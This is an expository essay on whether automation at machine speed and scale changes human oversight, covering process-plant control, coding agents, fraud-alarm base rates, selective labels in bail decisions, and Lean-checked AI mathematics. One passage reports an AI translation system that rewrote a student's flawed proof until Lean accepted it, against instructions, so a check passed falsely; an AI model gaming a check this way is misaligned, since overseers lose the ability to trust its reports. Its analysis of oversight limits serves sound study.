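# Does Automation at Machine Speed and Scale Change the Nature of Human Oversight?

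## The question, and the two main answers to it

Human oversight of automation means monitoring an automated system, judging what it does, and being able to correct or stop it. Engineers and psychologists first studied this work in settings such as process plants and cockpits, where the machine held a temperature or a heading steady. Newer systems also recognise objects in images, score people for risk, write text and carry out long tasks on a computer, often too quickly and in too large a volume for anyone to follow. Does this only make the supervisor's work harder, or does the work become a different kind of work? Writers on automation have given both answers, and both predate these newer systems.

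Two workplaces, some forty years apart, illustrate how much the conditions of oversight have changed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the first, an automated process plant such as a chemical works. An automatic controller keeps the process at its target values, or takes a batch through a planned course of values over several hours. The operator sits in the control room with displays and alarms, and for long stretches very little happens. The operator's job is to see that the controller works properly and, if it does not, to call someone more experienced or take over by hand.

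The second workplace is a software developer's desk in 2026. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers in their own research organisation who regularly run several AI agents at once. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions of its own, such as running commands or editing files. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once. In the paper's example, one agent builds a feature of the user interface, another looks for a bug in the server code and a third writes tests. The developer answers a question from the second while the others keep working, then reviews what the first has finished and sends it back with a further request. One participant, with five or six agents running, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". *ParallelPilot* cites an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful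 code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40.

The operator therefore has too little to do, while the developer has too much. The operator also knows what the temperature should be at any moment, but the developer receives code that could have been written correctly in many other ways. Both are still responsible for work that a machine does faster than they can follow.

### Stages of automation and positions in the loop

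Automation means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided it into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram does some of the gathering and analysing and leaves the choice to the radiologist. A coding agent carries out all four stages when it reads the existing code, works out what is wrong, chooses a fix and makes it.

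The stages matter for oversight because they determine what the supervisor sees. If a machine only carries out an action that a person chose, that person has already examined the situation, but if the machine also examined it, the supervisor may know the situation only through the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues, who were leading researchers, made the general point in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so it is not a discovery about AI.

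A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act without their approval, and *on the loop* if it acts while they watch and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. They place the border between levels five and six of the scale of machine authority published by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". A supervisor who does nothing therefore stops the machine at level five but lets it proceed at level six. Requiring approval also holds the machine to the person's pace. A veto leaves the machine at its own pace, so it helps only if the person can notice and act in time.

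One person can hold several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm each of the car's lane changes (in the loop) and can override the route it picks (on the loop). The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for the driver to intervene, but the driver may still be able to adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as a corrective role too, and call it anticipatory.

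They also hold that only someone on the loop is properly an overseer, because a person whose approval the process needs is part of the process. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "oversight" more broadly, for all the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, and they treat the in-the-loop arrangement as a common form of it. The broader usage suits the question better, because approval gates are among the first mechanisms to become hard to sustain when machines speed up. The narrower usage is still a useful reminder that someone in the loop who approves everything without judging it isn't overseeing anything.

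Two more terms describe how much of a system's work people examine. In case-by-case review, a person examines each output or action before it takes effect. In system-level oversight, people set limits on the system, test it, sample its work and correct it as a whole, without examining every case.

### The case for a break

The argument from speed goes back to a December 1959 lecture by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), concedes that people may well eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But over a limited range of operation, machines act much faster and more precisely than people, so a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it. People can still criticise what it did, but too late for the criticism to be relevant. To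 prevent a disaster, human understanding would have to develop as fast as the machine performs, and people may be too slow for that.

This argument doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. Wiener himself noted that machines can perform a task faster than people without being more intelligent in any way. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall but brakes too late has lost control of the car, even though the car isn't smarter than he is.

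Wiener also argued in the paper that being able to change a machine's course is not enough, because people may lack the information that would tell them to do so. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he gets no reliable sense of where his limbs are. An off switch lets people stop a machine, but if the machine handles incoming data faster than they can follow, they may not know when to use the switch until it is too late.

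Wiener's examples show that intervention can come too late even when a process is slow. In one, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The outcome depends on how fast the harm builds up compared with how fast news of it reaches someone who can act. Wiener wrote that the same difficulty arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales work together, whichever is faster. He therefore advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

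Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program learned to beat him, objected in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, he argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from such intentions by rules the programmer specified. This is a good answer to Wiener's claim that machines are original, but it doesn't address his claim about time. A program can follow its author's rules exactly and still finish before the author notices that one of them was a mistake. If anything, Samuel strengthens Wiener's practical advice, since he too places human control in what people specify before the machine runs.

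The paper's date makes it weak evidence of a recent change. If speed alone changes the nature of oversight, the change came with the checkers programs of the 1950s, or with the motor car. Recent writers who see something new therefore also point to other factors, chiefly volume and the kind of work machines now do.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) state the argument from volume more carefully. They argue that overseeing even one agent requires a reviewer who can keep up with the pace and volume of its decisions and make sense of them. Adding agents multiplies the actions and messages to review, and spreads the reasoning behind any one result across several agents. Reid and colleagues call the outcome "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and at greater scale than people can scrutinise,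 and review gradually becomes a formality, possibly long before a failure reveals the problem.

Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, puts this bluntly in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). He writes that people "cannot meaningfully track or supervise AI at machine speed and scale", and gives the example of a fraud model that may evaluate millions of transactions an hour. Kazim has an interest in the matter, since he urges companies to buy specialised tools for governing AI, but the weak point is his reasoning. His example shows that case-by-case review is impossible, and it does not follow that nobody can supervise the model. His own proposal is a form of system-level oversight, in which people write the rules, set the thresholds at which a system must halt or call for help, and answer for failures, while other AI systems do the monitoring.

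The other addition concerns the early stages of automation, gathering and analysing information. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the overseer's task has changed. The overseer of an older predictive system judged a single output, such as a risk score, mainly to make sure it was correct. With generative AI, the output is a long text or a program, and there is often no single correct answer to compare it with. Agents also produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes the same change as a move from supervising automated processes to evaluating work that an AI has made.

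*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a particular task, leave out a safety-critical signal they could otherwise have reported. People automate perception in order to catch hazards, but someone who relies on the machine is badly placed to notice when it misses an unexpected one, because an omission leaves nothing on the screen to disagree with. A controller's wrong action at least shows up in the plant. This seems a better argument than speed for the view that automation changes the nature of oversight. Slowing the machine down would give the supervisor more time to study its report, but the hazard would still be missing from it.

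### The case for continuity

The best statement of the other side is a five-page paper about process control by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She was interested in the job that remains after automation. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. One of these is monitoring the automatic system. Bainbridge described how long watches affect attention and skill, but she also argued that the monitoring job is impossible in principle.

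It starts with a plant that installed a controller because the controller does the job better than the operator. The operator must now check that the controller is doing the job well, which requires knowing what correct behaviour would be. In a batch process the right temperature changes over time, so knowing it takes special training or displays.

Bainbridge's central premise is that if the decisions "can be fully specified", a computer can make them more quickly than a person, take more dimensions into account, and apply more exact criteria. Bainbridge concluded that the operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. To do so, the operator would have to work through the same decision, with the same number of variables, in the same time, and the plant bought the computer because people cannot do that. The operator can only be expected to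 monitor the decisions "at some meta-level" and judge whether they are acceptable.

She also considered what should happen when the computer does something that strikes the operator as wrong. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement and intuitive reasoning are not adequate for the decision, it is hard to see why they should be adequate for overruling it. She concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task".

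To judge how much of this carries over to AI, we can start with the condition that a specification exists. A specification states the correct output exactly enough to check an actual output against it. Where one exists, the operator's failure to keep up is limited, because an engineer can recompute the decision the next morning, or a second computer can check the first one's output against the rule as it runs. Bainbridge recognized that a computer that can generate the required values should also be able to do the monitoring, but asked how the operator would then know that this computer is working.

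Much of what AI now does lacks such a specification. Most people can tell a dog from a cat in a photograph but couldn't write down an exact rule for doing it. For a program that labels photographs, only half of the central premise holds. The program is still faster than a person, but it doesn't apply a more exact statement of the right answer, because nobody has one. Whether it is following its rules is therefore no longer what people want to know. A person looking at a single photograph may be an excellent judge of whether the label fits, better placed than any operator in front of a batch reactor. But a second program has no rule to enforce, so using one in place of human checkers becomes unreliable in the very cases where there are too many photographs for people to check.

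The other condition, inadequate human judgement, also holds only sometimes. Developers who hand a routine task to a coding agent could often have done it themselves, but they want to save time. They are able to judge the result but lack the hours to do so. Supervising the agent is demanding for them, and more staff or a slower machine would make it possible. Supervision is impossible when someone must judge work that is beyond human ability. Both situations occur with AI, and describing the first as impossible leads to mistaken arguments about oversight.

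Bainbridge proposed that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate the operators can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted reliable automatic responses, not operator intervention. In 1983, then, she was already describing a world in which people had lost the ability to check a faster machine decision by decision and were left with a vaguer, higher-level kind of judgement. Kazim's proposal that people work at a level above the machine's rapid decisions and set its limits has much in common with her meta-level.

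Some recent evidence also supports continuity. Thomas Sheridan, a co-author of the four-stage model, had earlier described the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots as a cycle of planning the work, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised. The result was a modified version of Sheridan's cycle, with seven stages instead of five. Planning, teaching and monitoring keep their names, and the new stages include waiting, reviewing and fixing things by hand. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also reports that developers oversee an agent before it starts, by planning and configuring.

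The resemblance to Sheridan's cycle is limited evidence, because Park and colleagues showed participants the cycle before asking for the diagrams. They told participants not to feel bound by it, but some resemblance was still likely. The additions may be more informative than the parts that stayed the same. Review is now a separate stage, which someone judging a finished program needs much more than an operator with a target temperature on the display.

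### When a heavier workload becomes different work

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The continuity side can accept that the nature of oversight changed, but it holds that this happened decades ago, when automatic controllers first became faster than their operators, and that AI repeats the change on a larger scale. The other side holds that the change is recent. Deciding between them requires knowing what would count as a change in the nature of the work, as opposed to more work or less time to do it.

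A usable test of whether automation changes the nature of oversight is whether it changes any of three things: what the overseer examines (a single case or the system as a whole), when the overseer examines it (before or after it takes effect), or what evidence the overseer relies on (their own check or a machine's report). If none of these has changed, the overseer is doing the same job under more pressure.

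The distinctions that Baum and Laux draw give reasons for each part. Someone who watches decisions judges whether each one is acceptable, while someone who sets limits in advance judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, which takes a different sort of knowledge. The test for timing is whether the person can act before the output takes effect, however many hours that may be. A clerk who releases decisions in a batch every Friday can still prevent a bad one, while a person who reads the log a minute after the payment has gone out can only prevent the next. The test for evidence is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means.

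This last part would be trivial if it meant only that the overseer relies on a machine's report, because the operator of 1983 did that too when he read his instruments. It concerns whether the evidence comes from the system under supervision or from somewhere else. Plant engineers already made this distinction. Bainbridge passes on a suggestion, which she calls ironic but sensible, that the operator should get the main information about the process from directly wired displays and only the quantitative detail from computer-generated ones. If the computer went wrong, the operator would still have displays that did not depend on it.

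A developer who goes from one agent to three and still reads every line before it enters the product has perhaps three times as much work, but by the test it is the same kind of work. If the developer stops reading the code and relies on each agent's summary of what it did, the evidence has changed, even if there are still three agents and the developer still approves every change. If the agents may then release their own changes within fixed limits, and the developer checks a sample each week, what the developer examines and when have also changed.

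Long and colleagues built a tool for supervising coding agents, with a planning interface, a log of each agent's run and a dashboard that shows which agent needs attention. They had 16 developers do comparable short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate and supervised on average one more agent at peak. Their sense of control and their sense of having redirected the agents successfully did not improve significantly. With so few participants, and self-reports for the last two measures, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that keeping track of agents and checking their work are separate problems. Long and colleagues recommend that such tools give developers an easy way to get from the overview back to the code, which follows the same principle as the directly wired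 display.

Applying the test to the two workplaces doesn't fully support either camp. The plant operator had already stopped checking the controller's individual decisions, and judged from the state of the plant whether the controller was behaving acceptably. The developer who reviews each finished task before accepting it is closer to case-by-case review, at least while they can read the output as fast as the machine produces it. But the developer has no target value to judge the work against, as the operator did. That changes the job even when the machine waits for approval, and the change has nothing to do with the machine's speed.

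## What can be checked: calculation compared with perception, classification and prediction

A target value helps a supervisor because other people can work it out independently. Arithmetic is the clearest case. The rules of addition determine the total of a column of figures, so any two people who follow them will get the same answer. Calculation therefore meets Bainbridge's condition that a decision "can be fully specified", and the offices that once calculated in bulk relied on this to catch their mistakes.

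### Checking a calculation

The simplest way to check a calculation was to do it twice. In the eighteenth century Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, paid a network of people, called "computers", to calculate the tables of the *Nautical Almanac*, which sailors used for navigation. They worked at home from written instructions and printed forms. Lorraine Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2018) describes the check on each month's figures. A computer and an "anti-computer" worked them out separately, and a comparer looked for differences.

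In 1791 Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, began a project to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight others broke them down into simple steps. Then 70 or 80 workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, in duplicate. Nobody needed to understand logarithms to do the sums or to compare the two sets of results.

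Doing the work twice catches a slip by one worker, but not a mistake that appears in both copies. If Prony's mathematicians had given two workers the wrong formula, both could have added correctly and still reached the same wrong logarithm.

Other checks take less work than repeating the whole calculation. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk enters every transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so the total debits must equal the total credits. If the totals differ, somebody has made a mistake. But the books can be wrong even when the totals match, for example if a clerk charges the right amount to the wrong customer. A check digit applies the same idea to a single number. The last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN is set so that if you multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add up the results, the total is divisible by 10. This check detects any single mistyped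 digit, but it misses the swapping of a neighbouring 2 and 7, or the correct number of the wrong book.

All this still demanded close attention. When the almanac's managers tried to add an hour of overtime in 1837 to finish the calculations for Halley's Comet, the human computers protested that regular hours were already enough for such "oppressive and tedious application of the mind". Reliable calculating machines should have ended the need for such attention. People had often checked a machine's results by hand, but by the 1920s, according to Daston, they had come to equate automatic calculation with accurate calculation, and the arithmetic no longer needed much supervision.

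Psychologists who studied machine operators on the French railways in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation, from inserting the paper to clearing the numbers. The operator had to check the machine incessantly, along with the names on the papers and the figures going in. The psychologists thought nobody could sustain such attention for long without rest. Although Georges Bolle, who ran accounting at one of the railways, was obsessed with efficiency, he limited the women who punched cards for his machines to six and a half hours a day, for at most fourteen consecutive days a month. In that time each punched 300 cards of 45 columns.

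Supervisors also had more to do. At the *Nautical Almanac*, Leslie Comrie reported in the early 1930s that preparing work for the machines and their operators now made up 20 or 30 per cent of the total work. One calculation of the Moon's positions, which had previously required a single instruction to one man, now required 100 to 120 sets of instructions to six or seven people. Comrie had a reason to stress the burden, since he was explaining to the Admiralty why the almanac was a year behind, but the railway evidence supports his account. Daston concludes that the machines moved the mental effort to other tasks and people.

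That effort went to the parts of the job that the rules of arithmetic don't cover. Even a machine that adds without error will give the wrong total if someone mistypes a figure. People can check a machine's work against a specification, but they still have to look after whatever the specification leaves out.

### Judging an image without a rule

If a program labels a bus as a dog, anyone who looks at the photograph can see the mistake, but there is no exact rule for checking a million other photographs. Engineers instead ask people to label a sample, use those labels in place of a specification, and count how often the program disagrees with them. The count gives a good estimate of how often the program will err on similar photographs. Unlike an arithmetic check, which can find the particular line containing an error, it can't identify which unlabelled photographs the program got wrong.

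Perception is easier to oversee in one respect, because the program's answer does not change what is being judged. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which analyses how the labels in a dataset relate to what people want to know, places tasks with human-assigned labels among those where the truth does not depend on the decision. If a program mislabels a photograph of a bus, the photograph still shows a bus, and ten more people can look at it later if the first two disagree.

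When an image is harder to read, a person may not be able to check its classification by looking at it. Radiologists may disagree about a shadow on a mammogram, and looking again may not settle it. A biopsy can, but doctors normally take one only if someone found the shadow suspicious. In such cases, the image is closer to evidence for a prediction than to something a person can simply see.

### Thresholds, categories and false alarms

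Many classifiers score each case and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A bank that screens payments for fraud has to choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more fraud but also blocks more honest payments. A reviewer can find out whether a single payment was fraudulent, but cannot tell from that payment whether the threshold is right, because that depends on how the bank weighs losses from fraud against angering honest customers.

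Fraud has a legal definition, but people sincerely disagree about what counts as an abusive comment or a neglectful home. A reviewer who overrules a program that removed a joke as abusive may have found an error or may just hold a different view of abuse. Maskelyne's comparer knew that at least one of two conflicting figures was wrong and could send them back for recalculation, but two moderators who disagree may both have applied their own understanding of the category correctly.

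Even when the category is clear and the classifier is very accurate, reviewing alarms gives a misleading picture of how well the system works. Suppose the bank screens one million payments, of which 0.1 per cent are fraudulent (the base rate). The program correctly classifies 99 per cent of the fraudulent payments and 99 per cent of the legitimate ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
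| Fraudulent | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The program catches 990 of the 1,000 frauds. It also raises false alarms on 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments, or 1 per cent. About 9 per cent of its alarms (990 of 10,980) are therefore real. False alarms outnumber real ones because honest payments are far more common than frauds. If 10 per cent of the million payments were fraudulent, the same program would raise 99,000 real alarms and 9,000 false ones, so about 92 per cent of its alarms would be real.

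At the original base rate, ten out of eleven alarms a reviewer opens are mistakes, even though the program is right in 99 per cent of all cases. The share of false alarms is therefore a bad guide to the program's quality, and so is overall accuracy, since a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The reviewer never sees the ten frauds that the program missed, and cannot tell from the alarms how many there are. A worse program might catch only 495 of the frauds and raise 4,995 false alarms. About 9 per cent of its alarms would still be real, so each batch would look the same to the reviewer, but the program would miss 505 frauds instead of ten. To estimate how many were missed, someone has to check payments that raised no alarm. With the better program, only about one in 99,000 of those is fraudulent, so a random sample of 1,000 has roughly a 1 per cent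 chance of containing any. Some victims will complain, which helps the bank, but with many other classifiers nobody is in a position to report a miss.

A higher threshold would greatly reduce the reviewer's work. Suppose the program then catches 900 frauds and wrongly flags only 999 honest payments. The reviewer has 1,899 alarms to check instead of 10,980, and nearly half of them are real, but missed frauds rise from ten to 100. To the reviewer this looks like a great improvement, and it may be one, but the reviewer doesn't see the additional missed frauds.

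Human review can still add a lot. If a reviewer is also right 99 per cent of the time, and errs independently of the program, they will confirm about 980 real frauds from the original alarms and wrongly confirm about 100 honest payments. Real frauds then make up 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms, compared with 9 per cent of the original ones. As with the anti-computer, this gain depends on the errors being independent. A reviewer who sees only the details that misled the program may well make the same mistake.

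### Predictions and missing outcomes

When a fraud alarm goes off, there is already a fact to discover, but a prediction concerns something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a defendant will return to court. If a program puts the risk of failing to appear at 30 per cent, neither outcome shows that the estimate was wrong, because seven in ten such defendants should be expected to appear and three in ten to stay away. Testing the estimate requires records of what many people with similar scores did.

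That record is usually incomplete. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the problem of selective labels, which arises when past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. Risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict what defendants will do if released, but the record can't show what detained defendants would have done.

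Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them fail to appear. Nobody will ever learn whether the other 40 would have appeared, so if the judge had released everyone, the number of failures could have been anything from 12 to 52. If a program recommends releasing 20 of those 40, the court has no record of outcomes to check the recommendation against.

In statistical notation, let Y* be the outcome that would follow release, with 1 for a failure to appear, and let Z be 1 if the judge released the person and 0 if not. The recorded outcome is then Y = Z × Y*, so whenever Z is 0, Y is also 0, whatever the value of Y*. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that algorithms are hard to compare with judges because a judge may have information that the algorithm lacks. The detained may then differ from the released even if their files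 look identical. In that situation the paper obtains only partial answers, for a particular way of counting errors. Precise answers require assuming that, among people with the same recorded details, release was unrelated to Y*, and that every kind of person had some chance of release. The first assumption is false when a judge uses the extra information to release people who are more likely to appear.

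Institutions differ in which errors they can discover. A court learns what people do after it releases them, so it discovers its mistaken releases but not its needless detentions. Child protection agencies have the opposite problem. *Ground(less) Truth* notes that they observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for reports that someone chose to investigate. An agency can therefore discover that an investigation was needless, but it learns nothing more about a child whose case it dismissed unless somebody calls again.

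Acting on a prediction may also change what happens. If a family gets help after an alarm and no harm follows, the alarm may have been false or the help may have worked. The recorded outcome is also often a stand-in for the one people care about. Courts use re-arrest as a measure of reoffending, so someone who reoffends but is never caught counts as a success.

One remedy, proposed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, is to fill some of the gaps in the outcome data with expert judgement from cases where experts decide consistently. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a version of this in simulations modelled on a child maltreatment hotline, and the method does best in all of them except the one designed around its known weakness. The simulations score every method against the true outcome in every test case, which no real hotline could do. Experts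 may also agree because they share a bias, and filling the gaps with their decisions would then turn that bias into the standard of correctness.

### How deep the difference goes

People can check some of AI's perceptual outputs much more easily than arithmetic. Most people need several minutes and a sheet of paper to verify the product of two eight-digit numbers, and may well get it wrong, but they can tell a bus from a dog in under a second. Some predictions are easy to check too. A weather service always finds out the next day whether it rained, because its forecast doesn't affect the rain.

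Opaque systems also existed before machine learning. A benefits program with thousands of interacting rules may be exact in every detail and still baffle the caseworker who has to explain its decisions. Even calculating machines didn't work the way people did. Daston mentions one, the Seguin, that multiplied by treating numbers as polynomials in powers of ten instead of by repeated addition. Its users didn't have to follow that method to check its results, because they could multiply the numbers their own way and compare. Understanding how a machine works matters much less when people can get the answer another way.

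Many predictions can't be checked by another route. The usual fallback is human judgement, which has a problem close to the one Bainbridge found in the control room. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan. People are not very good at making such statistical predictions, he says, "so why would they be good at evaluating them?" Green gives no figures there, and the inference has exceptions. A reviewer who couldn't predict reoffending any better than the program might still notice that the file describes a different person with the same name. But this checks only the input, like the railway operator's check on the names, and not the prediction itself.

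So there is a difference in kind, and it lies in where a reviewer can get the right answer. The payment reviewer can find out whether an alarm is correct without relying on the program, so the review provides some check on it. The official who sees a risk score and a file often has no independent way to find out, and more time for each case would not provide one.

### Computer-checked proofs and the 722 manuscripts

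In autumn 2026 mathematicians faced AI output that was hard to understand and far too plentiful to read. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist may need far longer to referee one paper.

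The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. The company revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

The job of Maskelyne's comparer was to catch mistakes such as a wrong sign, and mathematics now has a mechanical equivalent. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a proof in full formal detail. *Lean: A Different Take on Verification* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is a program that tests whether every step follows by the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model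 wrote the proof, or on whether anyone understands it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and that none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out. If errors struck papers at random, all three would miss the Lean group about one time in six, and here a single error led to all three withdrawals. A better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel should reject a step with the wrong sign, because it doesn't follow from the step before. Lean itself has had a bug that could have let false proofs through. The old remedy is to export a proof and check it with a second, independently written kernel.

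Machine-checked proof has a large effect on oversight because people can trust a result without understanding its proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) find OpenAI's written solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, mostly incomprehensible, but the existence of a Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct. They value understanding highly and regret its absence, but for the purpose of checking, the proof is like the Seguin machine's product. The method also works for some software. De Moura's slides *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming* (2026) describe an AI that converted a compression library to Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this approach because correctness is easy to define exactly, since unpacking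 a file must give back the original. Nobody can write a similar condition for a pleasant user interface or a sound decision on bail.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3). The Lean version allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean will accept it as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass.

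That mistake would show up when the proof failed. A mistranslation is worse when the resulting statement is true, because it can then be proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum on that set. One faulty translation reverses the order of "there exists" and "for all". The result is only that, for each point in the set, there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is always true, because each point can be paired with itself. The kernel would accept a proof of this statement, but that proof would not establish the theorem.

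OpenAI's release had a more ordinary version of this gap. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise. It had promised formal versions of many proofs, with more to follow. But a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the check covers the result in the title. In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have its standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that, according to a separate build report, Lean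 accepted a proof of one counterexample. A single counterexample would disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim infinitely many.

Reading statements is much less work than reading proofs. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking the translation had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. But a short statement may rest on very long definitions. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial code written by an AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the groups involved, and considers the proof by the company Axiom's system by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already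 accept, because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and so impossible to prove. A proof is weaker evidence that the statement is right when the result is new.

AI systems now do much of the translating, and they can hide errors as they do it. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts examined a system that turns the steps of students' proofs into Lean. They judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One cause was that Lean rejected code containing the student's mistake. The system then revised the code until it compiled, correcting the mistake despite instructions to preserve it, so the check passed for a proof that the student didn't write.

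*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) has AI compare the statements as well. One model compares the formal statement with the original. Another translates the formal version back into plain English without seeing the programmer's comments, as a separate test of whether the meaning survived. A theorem counts as verified only if it passes both tests, along with checks for numerical errors and for proofs that work only because their assumptions can never hold. This is much like hiring a computer and an anti-computer, except that arithmetic can't settle a dispute between them. There is no exact rule for deciding whether a line of code captures what a mathematician meant, so if both models misread the theorem in the same way, only someone who knows what it was supposed to mean can notice.

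## Speed: when there is no time to intervene

A misread theorem does no harm while people look for the mistake. A car that drifts out of its lane, or a program that sells the wrong shares, does harm while its supervisor is still working out what is wrong. Oversight then has to fit into the intervention window, which is the time between the first detectable sign of an error and the point at which nobody can prevent its harm any more. The supervisor has to do four things in that time:

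time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

A faster machine usually leaves less time to intervene. The time a supervisor needs depends on the person, but also on alarms, displays and controls, so designers can shorten it. Sometimes harm builds up gradually, with no single deadline. A supervisor who needs ten minutes may still prevent most of the loss, but the loss grows with each extra minute.

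### How long drivers need

Partly automated cars, which signal the driver to take over when they reach the limit of what they can handle, provide some of the best measurements of the left side. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides the takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response, which correspond closely to the four terms above.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres. But the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so part of this range reflects how much time people thought they had.

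Comparisons within the same study are more informative. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, and drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. In a smaller set of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner after a warning they could hear than after one they could only see.

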